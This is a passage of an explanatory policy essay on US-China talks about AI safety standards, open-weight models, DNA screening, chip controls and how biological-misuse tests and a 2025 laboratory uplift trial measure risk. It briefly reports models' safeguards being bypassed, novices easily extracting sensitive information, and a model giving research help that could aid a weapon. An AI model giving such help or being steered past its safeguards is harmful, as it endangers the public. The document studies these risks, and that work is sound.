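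OpenAI has a commercial interest here as well. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford extensive testing, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models. At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that countries start more narrowly, by agreeing on points that none should find hard to accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

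### How China tests its own models

An agreement with China could build on existing Chinese standards. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 requirements set a common pass mark, which many Western schemes lack. A provider must ask its model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to 90 percent of them. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, and may refuse at most 5 percent of a set that it should answer.

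Most of these questions are about political and other prohibited content. The rules also apply to services offered to the public in China, so a developer can comply partly by using filters that are not included when a foreign user downloads the weights. Still, the rules show that Chinese regulators can impose a numerical test on a whole industry.

TC260 took a wider view in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, non-binding guidance released in September 2025. The framework discusses how defects in open models spread to the products that other companies build on them, and how people might lose control of AI systems. It also warns that models could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

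The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, regularly tests Chinese models. Companies register to take part, and CAICT issues certificates. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes CAICT's July 2025 assessment of 15 models for writing computer code. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT placed one model in its lowest risk category, three in the next, nine at medium risk and two at high risk.

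Most of CAICT's published findings do not name the models tested, according to ChinAI. For example, CAICT reported that "a domestic reasoning large model" released in 2025 produced far more harmful content when testers tried to manipulate it. Anonymity may persuade companies to take part, but a buyer or a foreign government cannot act on a warning about an unnamed model.

The work closest to Western practice comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI. In July 2025 they published a framework for managing the most severe risks, including biological and chemical misuse, hacking and loss of control. Under the framework, a developer should strengthen safeguards and limit deployment when a model crosses a "yellow line", and suspend development or deployment when it crosses a "red line". Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework to a range of Chinese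 and foreign models. It found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed a yellow line on biology and chemistry.

No law obliges Chinese developers to follow that framework. ChinAI cites an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI governance, explained that Chinese rules do not require regular adversarial testing of the most advanced models and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reporting to the government. According to Lee and Hedlin, oversight is also weak because several agencies share authority over AI, some lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

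China's government may be moving towards controls on release. Lee and Hedlin report in Delo that it has sent officials from the internet regulator and the economic planning commission to AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Such limits would be in tension with official support for open source. According to The Wire China (2026), President Xi Jinping's speech to an AI conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026 urged the audience to encourage open source, but also warned about the pace of AI. Lee and Hedlin do not say what the officials asked for or whether any laboratory agreed, so it is too early to count the talks as a restriction.

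### Where biological misuse appears on each side's list

Two governments can share a test only for a danger they both want to measure. Chinese and Western lists of AI risks overlap on biological weapons. They differ most over political content and disinformation, which take up much more of the Chinese lists.

A recent example is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and contributors came from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei and from organisations outside China. The report treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks because they already cause a lot of harm. It places biological misuse among the dangers that have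 caused few incidents so far but could be catastrophic, and it recommends tests and agreed thresholds for such dangers before deployment.

| List | Status | Treatment of biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| TC260's 2024 requirements | Regulators apply them to public AI services | A mention among long-term risks, with no test |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance | A named risk, with no threshold |
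| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary framework | A main category, with yellow and red lines |
| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Expert report | A severe risk that calls for tests before deployment |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Part of one of four risks that every signatory must assess |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies | Company policy | Capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards |

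The Chinese documents with the most official weight are the least specific about biology, and the only one with thresholds was written by researchers. In the West, companies set their own thresholds, though the EU Code requires its signatories to have them. Negotiators could fairly say that both sides recognise the danger, but they would have no shared threshold to start from.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

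The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirming that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep the models away from non-state actors. That goal is close to preventing misuse, but it is hard to reconcile with publishing model weights.

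On the weekend of September 19 and 20, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed how their countries might notify each other of serious AI incidents. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue. Xi then visited Washington. By September 26 both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

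Bessent came closest to shared testing in a speech in early November, when he said the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which quotes the remark, also names bioweapons among the dangers that worry both countries. Exchanging practices is much less than adopting a common test, but Loke and Casper had proposed this sort of work for their technical group.

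Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Other accounts do not support this. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and Trump called for cooperation, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

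Bessent gave the American account on television the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report mentions no agreement on testing. Even the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) noted on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how it would work.

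*Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), reports that Trump told journalists on November 20 that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and spoke of working with Xi on "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not say what the guardrails or the regulations would contain. The claim of an agreement therefore goes back at least to Trump, but no public text exists that a developer or tester could apply.

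On the day of the meeting, Trump had also told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He could reject worldwide rules and still make a deal with China without contradicting himself. But if Washington and Beijing agreed on a test and many other countries then adopted it, the result would look a lot like the global rules he rejected, unless adoption were voluntary. OpenAI's proposal seems to allow for voluntary adoption, since its standards would not by themselves require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

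The incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, as the legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He thinks the two countries should next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. Their leaders' next opportunity to do so was the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expected them to meet in mid-December.

### Mistrust, and the danger of sharing the tests

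Many people doubt that the two governments trust each other enough to agree on tests. After the September summit Trump said of the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up", and accused China of wanting to slow American progress. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" the day after the Shenzhen meeting and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips that week.

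The suspicion is mutual. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to others. Pakistan is a founding member of an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries. Loke and Casper accept that both sides may be tempted to "weaponize" safety standards. Remler's mix of safety tests and export controls would confirm Chinese fears that the standards are being used this way.

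Defenders of cooperation reply that talks can be kept to a narrow subject. Neither government gains if a terrorist uses a model to grow a virus, whichever country built the model. Rivals have also agreed on limited points before. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026), written before the Washington summit, Dylan Welch advised readers to expect little because recent talks had often ended in frustration, but still thought the talks could lay a foundation for more serious coordination later. That is a reasonable case for holding talks, but it gives no reason to expect fewer dangerous releases soon.

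The second objection, which is specific to testing, is that sharing the questions could spread dangerous information and spoil the test. A good test of dangerous biology contains questions whose correct answers would help someone build a weapon, and each additional institute that receives them increases the risk of a leak. The choice of questions can also reveal which steps a country's experts consider hardest, and American officials have long questioned whether China fully complies with the ban on biological weapons. A developer that has seen the questions could also train its model to refuse them while it still answers very similar ones.

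Governments could avoid much of this by sharing the method and keeping the questions secret. They would agree on the topics, the difficulty, the tools the model may use and how to score its answers, and each country would then write its own questions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly suggest that countries begin by exchanging methods and evaluating models jointly, with hazardous testing under controlled conditions, and only gradually explore accepting each other's results.

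Open weights also let countries compare their tests without disclosing the questions. American and Chinese testers could each run their secret questions on the same ten published models and compare the resulting rankings. Similar rankings would be some evidence that the two tests measure the same ability. They would not show that the pass marks were equally strict, so one country could still let through a model that the other would stop. The two sides would have to compare results for particular models to check this, and CAICT would then have to name the ones it rates as high-risk.

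## The case against relying on standards

Market-access conditions and international agreements work only if tests change what developers or hosts do. Some critics take the danger of misuse seriously but think standards will miss it, so they would rather build safer models, guard the supply of synthetic DNA or limit rivals' access to chips. Others defend open models, either because they expect the benefits to outweigh the added risk or because they suspect safety tests are a tool of trade policy.

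### Why standards may miss attackers

Someone planning an attack has no reason to choose a model that has passed a safety test. Dario Amodei made a similar point in a statement for Anthropic on July 27, 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He argued that a ban would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The Next Web observes more generally that restricting a capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules. In June, after American export controls led Anthropic to switch off two of its own models worldwide, the company had likewise said that other companies' models already had the capability that worried officials.

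Open weights make the problem harder because nobody can recall them. In an assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards (NIST, 2026).

This argument assumes that attackers can get a dangerous model without going through anyone the standard binds. Supporters of standards can reply that a test before release binds the developer, so it doesn't matter whether attackers would comply. If the developer withholds the weights, attackers can't download the model. Amodei opposes bans on use, but he wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says that China would have to take part for this to work.

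### Building safer open models at home

If dangerous open models will spread whatever the US government does, it could try to offer the world better open models. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that an American ban on open-weight models would leave the global market to China. Closed American models could not win it back alone, because they often cost more and users cannot modify them or run them on their own systems.

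Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Safety research can require a lot of computing power, and by one estimate he cites, the United States hosts 75 percent of the world's capacity. American researchers could develop better ways to remove dangerous capabilities from models and to build guardrails that users cannot easily remove. These methods would spread abroad through new American models. The US government could also share them with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

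To pay for this, Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government promises a set sum to any American laboratory, paid only once it delivers an open-weight model that meets published criteria for performance and safety. The government would take no stake in the company. Hedlin thinks the commitment would need to be tens of billions of dollars. Federal agencies would also favour secure American open models when buying models to customise and host themselves. Finally, developers of closed models could sell distillation rights, which would let American open-weight developers train their models on a stronger model's outputs.

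The plan still needs a standard, because the government would have to test each model's safety before paying. Payment may also influence developers that have little to lose from exclusion, but only American developers could receive it.

A hospital in Nairobi might switch to a safer American model if it were as good and as cheap, but an attacker could keep using a Chinese one. The plan would therefore reduce misuse only if Chinese developers adopted the American safeguards or fell so far behind that their models no longer gave attackers much help. The safeguards would also have to keep working after someone modified the model. Otherwise, the US government would have paid to distribute a more capable and equally dangerous model.

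Hedlin's diplomatic argument is more convincing. If American companies also published the weights of very advanced models, an agreement on open-weight models would no longer apply mainly to Chinese developers, and Beijing would have less reason to see it as an excuse to hold back China's industry. Hedlin's plan might then make shared standards easier to agree on.

### Guarding the step from computer to laboratory

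A person who gets dangerous instructions from a model still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make a virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes DNA synthesis as a critical control point, because this is where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known hazards and check who the customer is before shipping. Screening works the same way whether the customer got help from a Chinese model, an American model or a textbook.

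Screening has weaknesses too. Many systems look for sequences similar to known dangerous ones, but AI tools can design proteins that have the same function and a very different sequence. Chan and colleagues cite a model called ProGen, which designed working versions of a harmless enzyme that shared as little as 31 percent of their sequence with natural ones. A screening system that detects only known hazards could miss a dangerous protein redesigned this much. Chan and colleagues also note that laboratories increasingly have benchtop machines that make DNA in-house.

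Public-health preparedness would limit the damage if an attack succeeded. Disease surveillance, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production would also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so spending on these measures would do some good even if AI helped attackers less than people fear.

Relying on these defences makes sense only if enough of the danger passes through a physical step that somebody can watch. This is more plausible for biology than for hacking, which needs no delivery of materials. Supporters of standards can answer that the two kinds of protection work better together. Suppose that N people attempt an attack, safeguards on models stop a share m of them, and DNA screening stops a share s of the rest. The number who get past both is

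N(1 − m)(1 − s)

If 100 people try to misuse a model, and safeguards stop half of them and screening stops 80 percent of the rest, 10 get through. Without the safeguards, 20 would. The safeguards may help less in practice, because a person skilled enough to defeat them is also more likely to get past the screening.

The same reasoning supports downstream defences even when a developer controls its model. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, discusses Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models. In one case, Claude gave a user information about research that could have contributed to a weapon. Anthropic's filters did not block the response because the user's stated aim was to weaken a pathogen, which can be legitimate work.

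DNA screening also needs a shared standard. An attacker will look for a supplier that does not screen, and that supplier may be in another country. A government that focuses on DNA suppliers instead of AI models therefore faces much the same problem with foreign companies.

### Slowing rival developers through chip controls

Export controls on chips could delay the development of a dangerous model, before there is anything to test. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it makes too few advanced chips of its own. He mainly wants to stop authoritarian governments from using AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. He expects chip controls to reduce misuse more indirectly, by hampering the training of models that American law cannot reach. He also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation,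 which lets developers get more capability from the chips they have.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close a large gap in its export controls, which had let Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres abroad. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of the year. The rule covers overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing remotely to companies based in China. It also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to get export licences for advanced chips.

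The rule may already be affecting release plans. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule and that the new restrictions could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Both forecasts come from unnamed sources. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects the impact to vary because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

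Chip controls can reduce misuse only if computing power remains scarce for Chinese developers and somebody uses the delay to prepare. Enforcement has been weak so far. Singh reports that a former OpenAI researcher claimed several Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

Supporters of standards can object that chip controls do nothing about models that are already public. They can also object that the controls give developers no reason to improve their safeguards, because a careful Chinese laboratory gets no more chips than a careless one. The controls could also make cooperation on tests harder. Paxton warns that China might feel threatened if it is locked out of a technology that prominent Americans describe as a possible danger to humanity. He thinks China might even revise its view of American intentions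 on biological weapons, which could contribute to an arms race. Advocates of the controls can answer that the controls give testers and public-health agencies extra time that they need, but this makes the controls a complement to standards.

### The benefits of open models

Defenders of open models worry more about what people would lose without them than about how to stop their spread. On July 24, 2026, about a week after Kimi K3's release, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, although they sell mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend and that Anthropic did not.

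The signatories argue that open weights let small businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also expect outside researchers to find and fix more flaws in models they can inspect, and they warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

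The letter's signatories support benchmarking, evaluation and adversarial testing, but they want protections to follow from "real and demonstrated harms". This rule is sensible for fraud, where regulators can learn from many small incidents, but much less suitable for engineered pandemics, because the first demonstrated harm could be a catastrophe. The letter never mentions China, and its argument for American leadership only indirectly supports using Chinese models.

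Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, defended Chinese models in an Axios interview, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He called them "excellent" and said that American companies should be free to use them. He rejected the idea that a downloaded model gives Beijing a backdoor, arguing that companies can customise it and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. He also wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos, its restricted hacking-capable model, to everyone, and thought companies should make powerful models safer through testing and rapid fixes. Rapid fixes work well for a closed service, but an attacker who has downloaded a model can decline to install them.

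Huang acknowledged a commercial interest in the question, saying, "Free AI should be great for chips." Anthropic has an opposing interest because it sells closed models.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the best concrete evidence that open models help defenders. After the break-in of July 2026, commercial models' filters could not distinguish the company's investigators from attackers, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attacker's data left the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident, but added that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could offer looser filters to defenders whose identity it had checked, although small companies abroad might wait longer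 for approval.

One case from computer security is weak evidence about biology. Amodei agrees with the letter about access and competition, but not with its assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that capable models could let attackers quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if all went well. If he is right, preparedness has the same weakness. He wants tests before release to settle the question.

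A small difference in the estimated danger can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If publishing a model raised the yearly chance of one by 1 in 100,000, the expected extra cost would be $100 million a year, and businesses might easily save more than that by using the model. If it raised the chance by 1 in 1,000, the expected extra cost would be $10 billion. Two people could therefore agree about the benefits of open models and still disagree about whether to publish one.

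### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that builds the most advanced models, so they would bear much of the burden of standards written elsewhere. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to copy any American ban on Chinese open-weight models. It argues that a ban would most hurt British firms that cannot afford the largest American laboratories' fees, and that Britain should focus on what models do rather than who may have them.

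*As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3 and 87 cents from DeepSeek V4. Chinese models handled about two-thirds of the tokens from the Global South on OpenRouter in September 2026, according to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026).

Open weights also protect users from foreign governments' decisions. When Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in response to American export controls, its foreign customers could do nothing about it. A company in India that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it even if relations with Beijing deteriorate. The company can depend on the model because nobody can recall it, which is also true of dangerous models. But having one version does not guarantee access to the next. Shivam (2026) points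 out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China's own proposed controls leave Indian businesses unsure about future releases.

Beijing has appealed to these interests. In July 2026 Xi said that China's new AI cooperation organisation would "answer the call of the Global South", according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Xi Touts Open-Source AI and Takes a Swipe at U.S. Dominance*.

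The case for leaving open models alone on these countries' behalf holds only if they would lose more from restrictions than from misuse. Supporters of standards can answer that a pandemic would reach these countries too, and that many of them have weak health systems. Amodei also backs proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, which could leave these countries most of their cheap models. Such an exemption would help less when a cheap model is also among the most capable, as Kimi K3 was at its release.

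### The suspicion that safety is trade policy

Chinese officials were complaining that security was being used to hold back competitors before the DeepSeek order became public. In a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi objected to overstretching national security, according to DW. Ten days later, China's Ministry of Commerce described American threats of sanctions over distillation as "AI hegemonism" in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. It noted that nearly 200 American startups had urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models. Xi and the ministry were objecting to restrictions and sanctions, not to safety tests as such.

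Some evidence supports the suspicion. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the White House considered restricting Chinese models partly because it feared they could threaten the viability of American AI companies.

However, Beijing has cited misuse as a reason to control AI. In October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. A ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* warned that such technologies could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if malicious groups acquired them. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would cover model weights above certain thresholds, such as two trillion parameters for models trained on "important data". It would exempt open-source technology that is already public and simplify licences for other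 open-source exports. Beijing could also have commercial motives, since the wider proposal covers solar power and biotechnology, where Chinese companies are strong.

A safety test can be accurate even if officials have mixed motives for using it. Suspicion about those motives is a good reason to reject a standard only if officials would restrict foreign models regardless of the results.

### Which premises evidence could test

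Much of the disagreement is about facts, and researchers could test several of the premises without waiting for a disaster.

| Argument | Factual premise | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers avoid standards | They can get a dangerous model without a compliant developer or host | How attackers in known cases obtained their models |
| Safer American models would help | Users would switch, and the safeguards would survive modification | Market shares after release, and attempts to remove the safeguards |
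| DNA screening is a better use of effort | Suppliers would catch most dangerous orders | Authorised trial orders that use harmless stand-ins |
| Chip controls buy time | Limited computing delays dangerous capabilities | Scores of Chinese models before and after the controls tighten |
| Openness favours defenders | Open models help defence more than attack | Matched trials, run separately for hacking and biology |
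| Safety tests serve trade policy | Restrictions follow nationality and ignore scores | Treatment of American models that fail and Chinese models that pass |

Other disagreements are about values, so evidence cannot resolve them. They include how much everyday benefit people should give up to reduce a small chance of catastrophe, and how far an American standard should take account of a British startup's costs.

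## Whether the tests measure help with biological weapons

A government that bars a model for failing a biology test, or pays for one that passes, is relying on the test to measure the danger, which is difficult in biology. Testers can let a model attack a practice computer network and see whether it gets in, but they cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. "You can't test biology end to end," Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet, so testers also cannot check the tests against real cases. They therefore measure parts of the work, or harmless stand-ins for it, and have to judge how far the results apply to an attack.

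### From quiz questions to the laboratory

The cheapest tests are multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark automatically. The biology part of one widely used set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 of them. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. Another set, LAB-Bench, is closer to laboratory work. In one part, the model must find errors that the test's makers planted in published protocols. But an attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear how much this skill would help them.

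A model that scores low on these tests lacks textbook knowledge, so it probably can't help with anything harder. A high score is ambiguous, and leading models now get high scores on nearly all of the tests. Ho and Berg found that models were scoring close to the maximum on most published multiple-choice tests, so these tests could no longer show much difference between them.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by the non-profit SecureBio, is more demanding. Its 322 questions are about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and many include images. The question writers looked for problems that have no answers online and require tacit knowledge, the practical know-how scientists seldom write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. The latest models, working alone, scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times'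 *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. But an expert wrote each question and chose which details to include. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter or may not recognise a wrong answer.

Some testers give people as well as models longer tasks that require a design, a plan or working code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 biology novices work on eight sets of computer-based tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes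 for each question and could not use AI. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Question-and-answer tests can also miss what AI agents do with other software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites evaluations in which agents could already choose and operate specialised biological programs. A user with such an agent might need less expertise, even if the model's own knowledge of biology had not improved.

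None of these tests shows whether a person could do the physical work. Testing that requires a laboratory trial, which is slow and expensive.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content.

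Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. All received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. Their five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus that is not known to cause disease, and measure RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

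The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The uplift ratio was therefore 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

With so few successes, chance strongly affects the result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two participants could change it. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their rate would have been 7.8 percent and the ratio about 1.18, which would have looked like a small benefit.

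The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because the real rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence against an effect of that size.

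Results for the individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant. When the researchers divided the later four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

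### How to read an estimate of 1.4

After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62.

Suppose 20 of 100 novices could complete a task without AI. The table shows how many would complete it with AI at different points in the interval.

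| True ratio | Novices who succeed with AI, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 15 |
| 1.00 | 20 |
| 1.42 | 28 |
| 2.62 | 52 |

The trial's results are compatible with all four rows. AI may have got in the way slightly, made no difference, or more than doubled the number of successes. The researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 86 percent. That estimate is useful evidence, but it comes from a pooled analysis they chose after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered result.

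Whether the estimate is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing that threshold before a trial begins and then testing whether the results rule it out. The interval for a typical task ends well below 5, their example of a worrying ratio, so by this measure the trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. It would not reassure someone who worries about a doubling. Two governments that wanted a common pass mark would first have to agree on the threshold, which depends partly on how many people they think might attempt an attack.

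### Why newer models might help more

The trial tested models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a new analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on choosing the right materials and method, a step in the DNA task that requires no manual skill.

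The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because the right materials were among those they requested. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right materials and method in their final attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). Much of the failure came earlier, when models gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

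Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If better advice had led all of them to the right choice, and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But it shows that the trial's results don't necessarily hold for newer models.

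Specialists disagree about how much a lack of practical skill would still hold people back. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that biologists learn their techniques through years of repetition and mentoring, and that even transferring small amounts of liquid takes a lot of practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial's results partly support both views. More than half of the people without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for untrained people, but only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks.

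The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would first have to obtain, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, and might be more motivated and more skilled with AI than the participants. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

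Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Luca Righetti, who helped run the 2025 trial, wrote about the obstacles in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). He puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, more than he estimates for the VCT but less than for LAB-Bench. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Timing is another problem, since four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti suggests a trial every six months, with cheaper tests for each new model in between.

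He notes that this plan works only when a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release. For open weights, testers would have to finish the trial before release or predict its result from cheaper tests. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to make such predictions:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

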